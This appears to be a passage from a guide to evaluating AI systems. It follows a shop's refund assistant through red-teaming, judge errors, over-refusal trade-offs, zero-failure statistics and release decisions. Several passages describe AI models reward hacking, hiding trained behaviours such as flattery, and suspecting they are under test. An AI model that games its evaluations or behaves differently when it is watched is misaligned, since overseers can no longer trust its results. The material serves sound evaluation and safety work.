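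The other common problem is judging whether an attack succeeded. Like the shop's model grader, the judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes, and its error rates may differ between systems. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, it recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, which gives 46%. The first system looks 14 points worse, even though the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

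In one published case, changing the judge reversed which model appeared more resistant. Attack success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

The goals can be faulty too. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how subscriptions on adult websites work. The Microsoft researchers considered only one of the study's ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine helpfully would have looked unsafe.

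The refund shop's 20% per goal came from clerks attacking version A, with 50 attempts per goal. An automated attacker then makes 500 attempts per goal on version B and reaches 14 of the 40 goals, or 35%. The higher rate doesn't show that version B is less resistant, because version B faced ten times as many attempts from a different attacker. To compare the versions, the shop runs the automated attacker on version A for 50 attempts per goal. It reaches seven goals, or 17.5%, compared with five, or 12.5%, in its first 50 attempts per goal on version B.

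The results of seven goals and five goals can now be compared because the attacker, the set of goals and the budget are the same for both versions. Payment records decide success in both cases, so no judge can mistake one version's style for a failure. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and the shop would need to test more goals to tell whether one version is more resistant.

The paper's standard is probably too strict for almost any two companies to meet, since they won't share their goals, attackers and logs. This is mostly a reason not to compare companies by their published rates, and it matters less to a company comparing two versions of its own system. The paper recommends checking the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack. It also says that researchers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed records,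 which is another reason to log the failures.

### Anthropic's automated red team and its bug bounties

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the target date was 1 January 2027 and the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October.

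The comparison used bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026 on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* describes eight challenges and three generations of classifier, which made 24 combinations. For each one, Anthropic compared the automated system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 and equally well in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

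This is a better comparison than most by the Microsoft paper's standards, because both sides attacked the same questions and the same classifiers. Anthropic reported in November that the system, by then named Anvil, also produced more severe jailbreaks on average for the same number of requests, so its lead didn't come only from trying more often.

The 24 results aren't independent, because each challenge appears three times and an approach that beats one generation of classifier may well beat the next. Anvil's times also aren't comparable with people's, since Anvil runs many sessions at once and people have to stop for their jobs and sleep. The 430 hours that participants spent in one of the bounties are a fairer measure of human effort than the seven weeks it lasted.

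Resistance is better measured in requests than in days. In a separate test on hidden reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, and human experts needed about 102,200. A first success can be lucky, so this 235-fold difference isn't reliable by itself. But after about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally severe.

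Anvil's attacking model ran without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% at the first request, so an outsider couldn't get the same results with an ordinary Claude account. Running without safeguards makes Anvil better at finding faults before criminals do, but its results are a less accurate guide to what criminals can do today.

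People also came up with more kinds of attack. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attempts into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. The strategies that only people used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. So Anvil was the stronger attacker but used fewer strategies, at least in these samples. The results justify Anthropic's claim about its biological classifiers, but a company that dropped its bounty because of these results would lose a third of the known strategies. Some of those might work better if a stronger attacker tried them.

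### Refusals of harmless requests

An assistant that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators who report a system's resistance to attack should also report the share of harmless requests it refuses.

Anthropic faced this trade-off with an early version of the classifiers used in the 2025 contest. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic thought it might not be practical to release because it "refused too many harmless queries" and cost a lot to run. An updated version resisted almost as well in automated tests with 10,000 generated attacks, and increased refusals by only 0.38%.

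Suppose the shop's engineers offer a stricter version of the refund assistant:

| Version | Success per goal within 50 attempts | Honest requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 2% |
| Stricter | 5% | 14% |

With 10,000 customers a month, nearly all of them honest, the stricter version would turn away about 1,200 more people who deserve a refund. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which attacks it stops. If it stops strangers from taking buyers' money, the shop may accept some of these wrongful refusals while it looks for a narrower fix. If it stops only late refunds, the refusals clearly do more harm than the late refunds would.

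When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both detection and false-positive rates for a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

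If about 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations are attempted fraud, a filter with a 78% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 16 of them, along with about 100 honest conversations. Roughly six in seven flags would be mistakes. That may be fine if a clerk reviews each flagged conversation, but not if the system refuses automatically.

The choice of harmless requests affects the second number as much as the choice of goals affects the first. Almost any version will handle a buyer returning a kettle on day 12, so the shop should also include honest requests that resemble fraud, such as those from a gift recipient who doesn't know the order number or a customer whose first refund really did fail. It should report these separately from a random sample of ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety test should check whether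 the model did the right thing with a given input, and for most of the shop's inputs that means paying the refund.

### Discovery and measurement

Some researchers doubt that red teaming should produce rates. Anthropic described it in 2024 as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likewise accepts that much red teaming is meant as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible. Such a proof needs no denominator, random sample or matched budget.

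A team looking for faults should drop the goals that seem hopeless and pursue the one it nearly achieved, but a team measuring resistance has to make its 50 attempts at every goal. If the shop's red team had pursued whatever looked most promising, it might have found the fault with strangers' cards on the first morning and spent the rest of the week exploring it. The share of attempts that succeeded would then have depended more on how the team spent its week than on the assistant's resistance.

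Recent work by Anthropic is the best evidence that red teaming can still measure a system's resistance, within limits. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Running the library took three hours, compared with about a day for the full process, and ranked the classifier versions in the same order. As those versions improved, extraction also became less successful in real traffic. Most attack success rates lack this kind of outside check, though it is not conclusive here because the defences also changed in other ways.

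In this way, Anthropic measured the relative strength of a few versions of one safeguard against one attacker. Neither the library, the traffic figures nor a campaign with no successful attacks would justify saying that a system resists 95% of attacks, because nobody has a complete list of attacks from which to calculate that percentage. The library also depends on strategies already discovered, so it will go out of date as attackers find new ones.

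The shop should therefore let its red team search freely first, with no targets for the number of attempts. It can then turn the confirmed findings and close variants of them into a fixed list of goals, and test each new version against that list with the same automated attacker and budget. The shop can use the rate from these tests to compare this month's assistant with last month's. The free search must continue alongside them, preferably with new people.

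## Working out what a test with no failures proves

None of the shop's 300 simulated conversations ended with a refund going to the wrong person, so the observed failure rate was 0%. The red team later caused this failure three times in 2,000 attempts. A test with no failures can't prove that a failure never happens, but the shop can use it to calculate a limit that the failure rate is probably below.

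### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant pays the wrong person in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another. Each goes well with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, the chance of 300 clean conversations in a row would be about one in five million, so the shop can rule that rate out. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 74%, so the shop can't rule that out. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

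(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it for any series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that an operation with no complications so far still carries a risk.

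For the refund assistant, the limit is 3/300, or 1% of conversations. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 customers would make about 100 wrong payments a month. To bring the limit down to one a month, the shop would need 30,000 test conversations with no wrong payments. These would cost about $4,350 at the 14.5 cents each that Barres and colleagues paid.

The limit is a cautious bound rather than a forecast, and using it as a forecast can make a danger look smaller. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a blood test for rare disorders that had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter tested positive. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.023%, which gave the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate was about a third as high, which gave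 her a 5.3% chance.

### Thirty scenarios run ten times

The 1% limit depends on 300 independent results, but the shop ran 30 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario always agree, the last nine add nothing and only 30 results count. The rule of three is slightly rough for so few results. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which would allow about 95,000 wrong payments in a million conversations.

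The truth usually lies between these extremes. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario, the *effective sample size* is approximately:

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 between repeated agent runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that may require tools. Repeated verdicts from a model grader can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven models judged the same answers ten times each. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

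In the shop's simulation, most scenarios always succeeded or always failed, so the correlation for success was about 0.79. If wrong payments cluster in the same way as other failures, the effective sample size is about 37 and the limit on wrong payments is about 8%. This is only a guess, because the shop has no wrong payments on record and can't measure how they cluster. It should therefore publish both the 1% and 9.5% limits and say what each assumes.

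The shop could have run 300 of its 324 combinations once each for the same money. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Repeating a scenario many times can reveal failures that are rare within it, and ten runs without a failure are weak evidence against such failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. With 10,000 answers sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

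Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such rates that matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model was 100 times as likely to write an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The shop probably can't use this method, because it rents its model and can't alter the model's internals.

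A developer can also measure each request's chance of producing a bad answer, even if none appears in a single try, and extrapolate from the highest chances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast is more useful than a count of zero failures, but it still assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones.

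### Which conversations count

The assistant has little opportunity to pay a stranger when it is talking to the rightful buyer. If someone other than the buyer was asking in ten of the 30 scenarios, only 100 of the 300 conversations are relevant, and the upper limit on the failure rate in such conversations is 3%. If all runs of a scenario always have the same result, the limit is 26%.

Tests can also include trials in which the system had no chance to fail. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited 43 attacks that tried to plant instructions in the files, emails and databases an agent would read. In 39 of them, the test software never put the instructions where the agent could find them, but still counted each as a trial. If all 43 attacks had failed, the upper limit on their success rate would have seemed to be about 7%. Counting only the four that were delivered,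 it would have been 53%.

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate still depends on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an evaluation procedure raised a signal when there was nothing to find. It found no false signals in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false signals. Counting each component once for each set of conditions changes the result to 0 out of 54 and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper based its safety verdict on the 20 components, with a tolerance of 20% set in advance.

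A limit on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of situations that the test included. If every simulated customer paid by bank card, a million conversations without a failure would put no limit on the failure rate with gift cards. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy doesn't cover requests that differ in kind from the tested ones.

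### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

The rule of three leaves out anything people knew before the test. Winkler and colleagues describe a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, although the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors assume at the start that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%. Doctors with different starting assumptions would get different limits from the same 167 patients.

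A *likelihood ratio* separates what the test contributed from what people believed beforehand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to two possible failure rates, an unsafe one, p, and an acceptable one, rp, where r is less than 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it at the unsafe rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

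Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

The shop updates the odds that the system is unsafe by multiplying them by Λ. Suppose it considers a wrong-payment rate of 1% unsafe and 0.5% acceptable, and thinks the two equally likely. After 300 independent clean conversations, Λ is (0.99/0.995)³⁰⁰, or about 0.22. The odds in favour of the acceptable rate rise by a factor of 4.5, and the probability of the unsafe rate falls from 50% to 18%. If only 30 results count, the factor is 1.16 and the probability falls only to 46%.

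Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a chosen factor, F:

n ≈ ln(F)/(p(1 − r))

Kaur's exact figures, with the acceptable rate set at half the unsafe one, are:

| Unsafe rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

For a failure rate of 1%, the rule of three requires only about 300 conversations, fewer than the 458 needed for a likelihood ratio of ten. The rule is based only on the probability of a clean record if the system is unsafe, while the likelihood ratio also includes the probability of a clean record if the system is acceptable. Even at the acceptable rate of 0.5%, 300 conversations would include at least one failure 78% of the time.

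The factor to aim for depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are equally likely before testing, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100.

The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's term for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 1,000 independent conversations, a clean result can shift the odds towards safety by a factor of about 154 if the unsafe rate is 1%, but only 1.65 if it is 0.1% and 1.05 if it is 0.01%. Summarising or relabelling the same results can't raise the ceiling. For very rare failures, the shop needs another kind of evidence, such as payment software that blocks payments to any card except the buyer's.

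### A clean result against one failure

Kaur shows that whether one observed failure is more informative than many successes depends on how common the failure would be. People often assume that it always is. The table compares no failures with exactly one failure in 520 trials, the size of a widely used public set of harmful requests. The acceptable failure rate is again half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe rate | No failures | One failure |
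|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards safe | 6.8 towards safe |
| 0.2% | 1.7 towards safe | 1.2 towards unsafe |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards safe | 1.5 towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safe | 1.95 towards unsafe |

At a failure rate of 1%, the shop would expect about five failures in 520 trials, and at 0.5% it would expect two or three. A test with no failures would be unlikely if the system were unsafe, so it is strong evidence of safety. A single failure is also evidence of safety here, because it is fewer than expected at either rate.

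When the unsafe rate is 0.01%, the chance of a clean result is about 95% at that rate and 97% at the acceptable one. A clean result therefore barely changes the odds that the system is unsafe, while one failure nearly doubles them. One failure can't more than double the odds, because the unsafe rate is only twice the acceptable one. The two results shift the odds by the same factor, in opposite directions, when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. With more trials, this happens at a lower rate.

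The discussion so far concerns how often a failure happens. A single confirmed payment is enough to disprove the claim that the assistant can never pay a stranger. The payment needs to be confirmed because automated scorers can mistake harmless responses for successful attacks. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that typical pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of successful attacks but also wrongly flag about 30% of harmless responses. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, such a scorer would raise about 300 false alarms for every real success it caught.

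### When a failed attack is evidence

Suppose the shop hires a new red team, which spends a week trying to get money sent to a stranger and fails. The assistant may be secure, or the team may not be very good. To tell how much the failure means, the shop needs two probabilities: q₁, the chance that such a campaign would succeed against an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it would succeed against a safe one. For n independent failed campaigns:

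Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

| Chance of success against an unsafe system | Chance of success against a safe system | Shift towards safety from one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Factor of 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Factor of 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None |
| 5% | 1% | Factor of 1.04 |

The campaign in the top row would usually break an unsafe system and usually fail against a safe one, so its failure is good evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the unsafe rate were 0.1%. In the third row, the campaign succeeds against almost any system, so a failure probably means that the campaign went badly. In the last row, the attackers are so weak that they would nearly always fail, whether or not the system was safe. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a failed attack informative unless the rate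 is much lower against safe systems.

If a red team sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial needs a fresh start with different people and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

To estimate q₁, the shop needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the weakness. It could remove the identity check from a copy of the assistant and have several teams attack that copy without telling them about the change. To estimate q₀, the shop would have the same teams attack a copy that it has good reason to think is safe. Suppose eight out of ten campaigns succeed against the weakened copy and one out of ten against the safe one. One failed campaign against the real assistant would then multiply the odds that it lacks the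 weakness by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. But with only ten campaigns, the shop can't rule out that q₁ is just 45%, which would reduce the factor to about 1.6.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built positive controls on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and not to admit it. An auditing agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Even if an auditor with the 58% rate never raised a false alarm, finding nothing in one audit would lower the odds that the model has such a behaviour by a factor of only 2.4.

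The rate also depended heavily on the fault. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The positive control must therefore resemble the weakness the shop is worried about. A missing identity check may be much easier to find than a subtle flaw in how the assistant handles gifts.

Failed attempts are also weaker evidence of safety against attackers who can keep any progress they make. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous four-step task in which an evaluator has tested each step ten times without a success. They ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the record no longer supports a 1% limit on the chance of completing the task. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the attacker back to the start,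 but only ten if the attacker keeps each completed step. The shop should check whether a thief who passes the identity check in one chat still counts as verified in the next.

### What the calculations assume

Test results can be dependent on each other even when every scenario is different. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, all the results may share that one cause, and a thousand conversations without a failure could show little more than that the model behaves well when it detects a test. A positive control may not detect this problem, because the weakened copy may not change its behaviour in the same way.

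The scoring rule also has to stay fixed. When Shaw rescored the same 258 recorded attacks under a different rule, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The original rule had counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required it. A rule that is too narrow misses real failures. If the grader detects only 60% of wrong payments, 300 independent conversations with no detected failures put the upper limit on the rate of wrong payments at about 1.7%, not 1%.

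Before the test, the shop can choose a broader rule that counts every skipped identity check as a failure. Skipped checks should be more common than wrong payments, so finding none is stronger evidence. But that evidence is about skipped checks, and the shop still has to show that wrong payments depend on them. If it picks the rule after seeing the results, it can make almost any set of results appear free of failures. Rerunning the same scenarios after each repair has a similar effect, as it did with saved attacks.

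The likelihood ratio also depends on which two failure rates the tester chooses to compare. With 300 independent clean conversations and an unsafe rate of 1%, the odds shift toward the acceptable rate by a factor of 15 if that rate is 0.1%, by 4.5 if it is 0.5%, and by only 1.35 if it is 0.9%. A company that reports just "15 times more likely to be safe" has left out the two rates behind that number. The true rate may also be neither. The shop should choose both rates before testing, based on how many wrong payments it could tolerate, and publish them with the result.

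## Using the four results together to decide on release

The shop now has a result from each method and has to decide whether to let customers use the assistant.

| Method | Result | What the figure counts | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 88% pass rate | 176 of 200 prewritten tasks | The true rate could be 83.5% to 92.5% |
| Simulation | 77% success at 90% pairwise coverage | 231 of 300 conversations in 30 scenarios | 11 pairs of values are untested |
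| Human review | About 79% approval, kappa 0.46 | Ana accepted 80 of 100 replies, Ben 78 | They disagreed about 18 replies |
| Red teaming | 8 of 40 goals reached | Goals with a success within 50 attempts | More attempts might reach more goals |

### Why an average is meaningless

Someone will probably ask for one overall score. To get it, the shop would count the red team's result as 80% of goals not reached, and then average the four:

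(88 + 77 + 79 + 80)/4 = 81%

The 81% average combines shares of four different things (tasks, conversations, replies and attackers' goals), so it isn't the rate at which anything happens in the shop. An assistant that scored 98%, 97% and 99% on the first three would also average 81% if attacks reached 28 of the 40 goals. The average also depends on when the red team stopped. After ten attempts per goal, the team had reached only three goals, so stopping then would have raised the same assistant's average to 84%.

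NIST faced a similar problem in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. ARIA has three testing levels: *model testing* (the fixed prompts), *red teaming* and *field testing* (the ordinary users). NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the planned result as a tree of scores instead of a single number. *Branching Out* (2025) explains the mathematics of such trees, which combine individual answers step by step and keep the intermediate scores visible.

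In the three examples that NIST published, the score at the top of the tree equals the worst score from the three testing levels, with higher scores being worse. The meal planner's top score was 6.30, from model testing, while an average of the three levels would have been 4.16. Taking the worst score keeps one bad result from being hidden by an average, but the meal planner's 6.30 came from only eight prompts. Some scores lower in the tree are still averages. For example, the TV application's field-testing score is halfway between the testers' score and the annotators'.

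The shop can't base its decision on its worst result either, because the four figures have no common scale. Nobody can say whether 77% success in simulation is worse than attackers reaching eight goals. The shop can instead decide separately what each claim requires.

### A threshold for each claim

The shop should set its thresholds before testing, because people who have already seen a result of 88% will tend to find 85% a sensible minimum. *PREP-Eval* provides a step-by-step protocol for *pre-registration*, which means recording the plan before the results exist.

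Each threshold should follow from the consequences of a failure. If the clerks have time to correct 200 of the 10,000 conversations a month, at least 98% have to succeed. This kind of calculation doesn't suit payments to strangers, so the shop allows none.

| Claim | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It handles known requests | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 85% | 83.5% | No |
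| Clerks can keep up with its mistakes | Success rate, weighted by real frequencies, at least 98% | About 99% | Yes |
| It handles unusual combinations | Every pair tested, and no scenario that always fails | 11 pairs untested, five scenarios always fail | No |
| Clerks would send its replies | At least 85% approval after settling disputes | Between 70% and 88% | Unknown |
| It resists cheating | No critical or high-severity finding within 50 attempts per goal | One of each | No |
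| It serves honest customers | At most 2% wrongly refused | 2% | Yes |

The pass rate of 88% is above the 85% threshold, but with 200 tasks the assistant would have had to pass at least 179 for the whole interval to be above it. Both clerks accepted 70 replies and at least one accepted 88, so the shop can't tell whether the approval rate is above 85% until it settles the 18 disputes.

If release requires six separate passes, an assistant with a 95% chance of meeting each threshold, independently of the others, would meet all six only about 74% of the time. The shop could therefore allow one retest with new tasks or replies, if it also writes that rule down in advance. Passing a retest would not override a confirmed payment to a stranger.

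### When the results disagree

Two results may disagree because one of them is wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends checking every score for known distortions, including broken tasks, leaked answers, refusals and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. One of its examples is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six once METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

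At the shop, the pass rate is nine points higher than the approval rate. The margin of error on that gap is also about nine points, so the gap may be due to chance. To find out, the clerks can review replies from tasks that the assistant passed. If they reject a reply because it leaves out the next steps, both results can be right, since the program never checked for next steps. If they reject it because the amount is wrong, either the clerks or the stored answer must be mistaken. The clerks should also review some of their colleagues' replies, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes.

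When the pass rate on the fixed dataset is high but the simulation results are poor, engineers should sort the failures by factor, which takes a few minutes. Of the shop's 69 failed conversations, 50 came from the five scenarios in which the payment tool responds late and the assistant pays twice. The assistant succeeded 92% of the time in the other 25 scenarios, so this one fault explains the gap. The fixed dataset missed it because the payment tool always works there. If the failures had been spread evenly, the engineers should have read some transcripts to check whether the simulated customers had followed their instructions.

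Version B of the assistant scored 81% in simulation but succeeded with only 60% of people. The shop should first confirm that both tests used the same scenarios and grader, and then find where the conversations with people started to go wrong. If this often happened when a person gave only half of the necessary details, the engineers can make the simulated customers leave out as much and rerun the simulation. A fall to around 60% would support the explanation that missing details caused the gap. Because its customers are people, the shop should plan on the 60% in the meantime.

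A system can perform well in ordinary use and still be easy to attack, because honest customers aren't looking for weaknesses. The shop first needs to check how serious the successful attacks are and how much effort they take. Attackers got payments sent to strangers in only 0.15% of all attempts, but all three successes came from two goals with 100 attempts between them, or about one success per 33 conversations. At six minutes per conversation, a thief would need about three hours and 20 minutes for each success, and would make $60 an hour if the item cost $200. OpenAI makes a similar point about tests with repeated attempts, where a low success rate can still matter if the attacker is able to keep trying.

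### The decision

The shop shouldn't let this assistant issue refunds yet. It missed three thresholds, and the failure the shop would not accept even once has happened three times.

Better instructions for the model wouldn't be enough, because the shop would need tens of thousands of conversations without a failure to confirm that they had worked. It is much easier to change the payment software so that it sends money only to the card or account that paid for the order. The software should also refuse a second refund for the same item, even if the first is still in progress. That rule would stop both the 50 double payments in the simulation, which came from honest customers and a slow tool, and the 12 second refunds that the red team obtained by cheating. A date check would stop the late refunds.

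These rules will also block some honest customers, such as a buyer who has closed the card they paid with. The assistant should pass those cases to staff, and the shop has to measure wrongful refusals again after the repair.

Before launch, the shop should also run scenarios for the 11 missing pairs, correct the failures found with the fixed dataset and settle the disputed replies. The owner has to decide whether a parcel left with a neighbour justifies a refund on day 31. The red team, including people who know about the repairs, then gets another 50 attempts at each goal.

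If the assistant now meets every threshold, the shop can offer it to one customer in 20, with a clerk approving every payment. Clerks get tired and miss things, so their approval should supplement the payment software's rules, not replace them. A month of this trial would produce about 500 conversations. Even if none led to a wrong payment, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate, or 60 wrong payments a month at full traffic, so the software's rules have to stay however well the trial goes.

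A quicker option is to launch an assistant that answers questions and leaves all refunds to clerks. The serious failures so far all involve payments, so this version would need fewer repairs, but it would still have to reach 85% approval.

### The order of work

Cheap tests can run all the time, while expensive ones have to wait for changes that justify them.

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| After every change | The fixed dataset and saved failures |
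| Every week and before any release | The simulation, and an automated attacker with a fixed list of goals |
| Before a major release | Review by clerks, conversations with people, and a free search by the red team |
| After release | Checks on live payments and conversations |

A new model, a new tool or a limit above $200 would count as a major release. The shop should also rerun the cheap tests when the developer updates the rented model, even if its own engineers changed nothing.

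Cost alone shouldn't decide the order of the tests. A day of red teaming early in the project might have exposed the fault with strangers' cards before the engineers had finished the payment software. Finding it late means redesigning part of the system and repeating the tests.

### Turning findings into regression tests

When the red team gets money sent to a stranger's card, the shop saves the order record and the attacker's messages as a test, which passes if only the buyer's card receives money. The shop then runs this test after every change.

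Saving the attack as a fixed task loses part of it, because the attacker wrote the fourth message in response to the assistant's third reply. A new version may reply differently, and the saved message may then no longer make sense. The shop can keep the opening message as a fixed task and give the attack's goal to an automated attacker, which can adapt to the new replies. Replaying only the exact attack would make the repair look better than it is, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

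Findings from human review lose the reviewer's judgment when engineers turn them into automated checks. If a clerk rejects a refusal because it sounds cold, an engineer can add "acknowledges the customer's disappointment" to a model grader's rubric. The assistant may then pass by opening every refusal with the same sentence of sympathy, which the clerk would still dislike. The clerk can also notice new problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

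The shop should keep saved failures in a separate file from its ordinary tasks. If it added 20 saved attacks to its 200 tasks and the repaired assistant resisted them all, the pass rate would rise from 88% to 89%, even though the assistant handled no more of the original requests correctly. As with ordinary tasks, the shop should withhold some variants of each attack from the engineers.

### The Swiss cheese model

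In the Swiss cheese model, which Anthropic borrows from safety engineering, a failure gets through only if every layer of checks misses it. The shop's results support combining methods, since the simulation found a fault that the fixed dataset couldn't.

The four methods together give more protection if they miss different faults. Suppose each one finds 70% of the assistant's faults. If each method's misses are independent of the others', all four together miss 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the faults.

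Now suppose that 10% of faults are ones that none of the four can detect. Each method still finds 70% overall, which means it misses about 22% of the remaining faults. All four together then miss:

10% + (90% × 0.22⁴) ≈ 10.2%

That is nearly 13 times as many, although no method has become worse. A fifth method with the same blind spot and the same 70% rate would hardly help, because the share of faults missed can't fall below 10%. A method that finds only half of all faults but doesn't share the blind spot would cut that share to about 5%.

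All the shop's tests shared a blind spot because they used the same copy of the order database, in which nothing changes during a conversation unless the assistant changes it. In the real shop, a clerk might refund the kettle by phone while the customer is still chatting with the assistant. The fixed dataset, the simulation and the red team could never produce that situation, and the clerks reviewed conversations in which it never arose. To find any fault in how the assistant handles such a change, the shop would have to make the database change mid-conversation, or try the assistant on live orders under supervision.

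Tests can miss problems if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to do badly on purpose, such as the possibility that a high score would block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release if the model suspects it is being tested.

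### Monitoring after release

Once customers are using the assistant, the shop can check things that no test could. Every night, a program can compare the refunds in the bank's records with the orders to look for wrong amounts, wrong cards and duplicate refunds, without relying on customers' complaints. The shop can also count how many people give up halfway or come back about the same item within a week.

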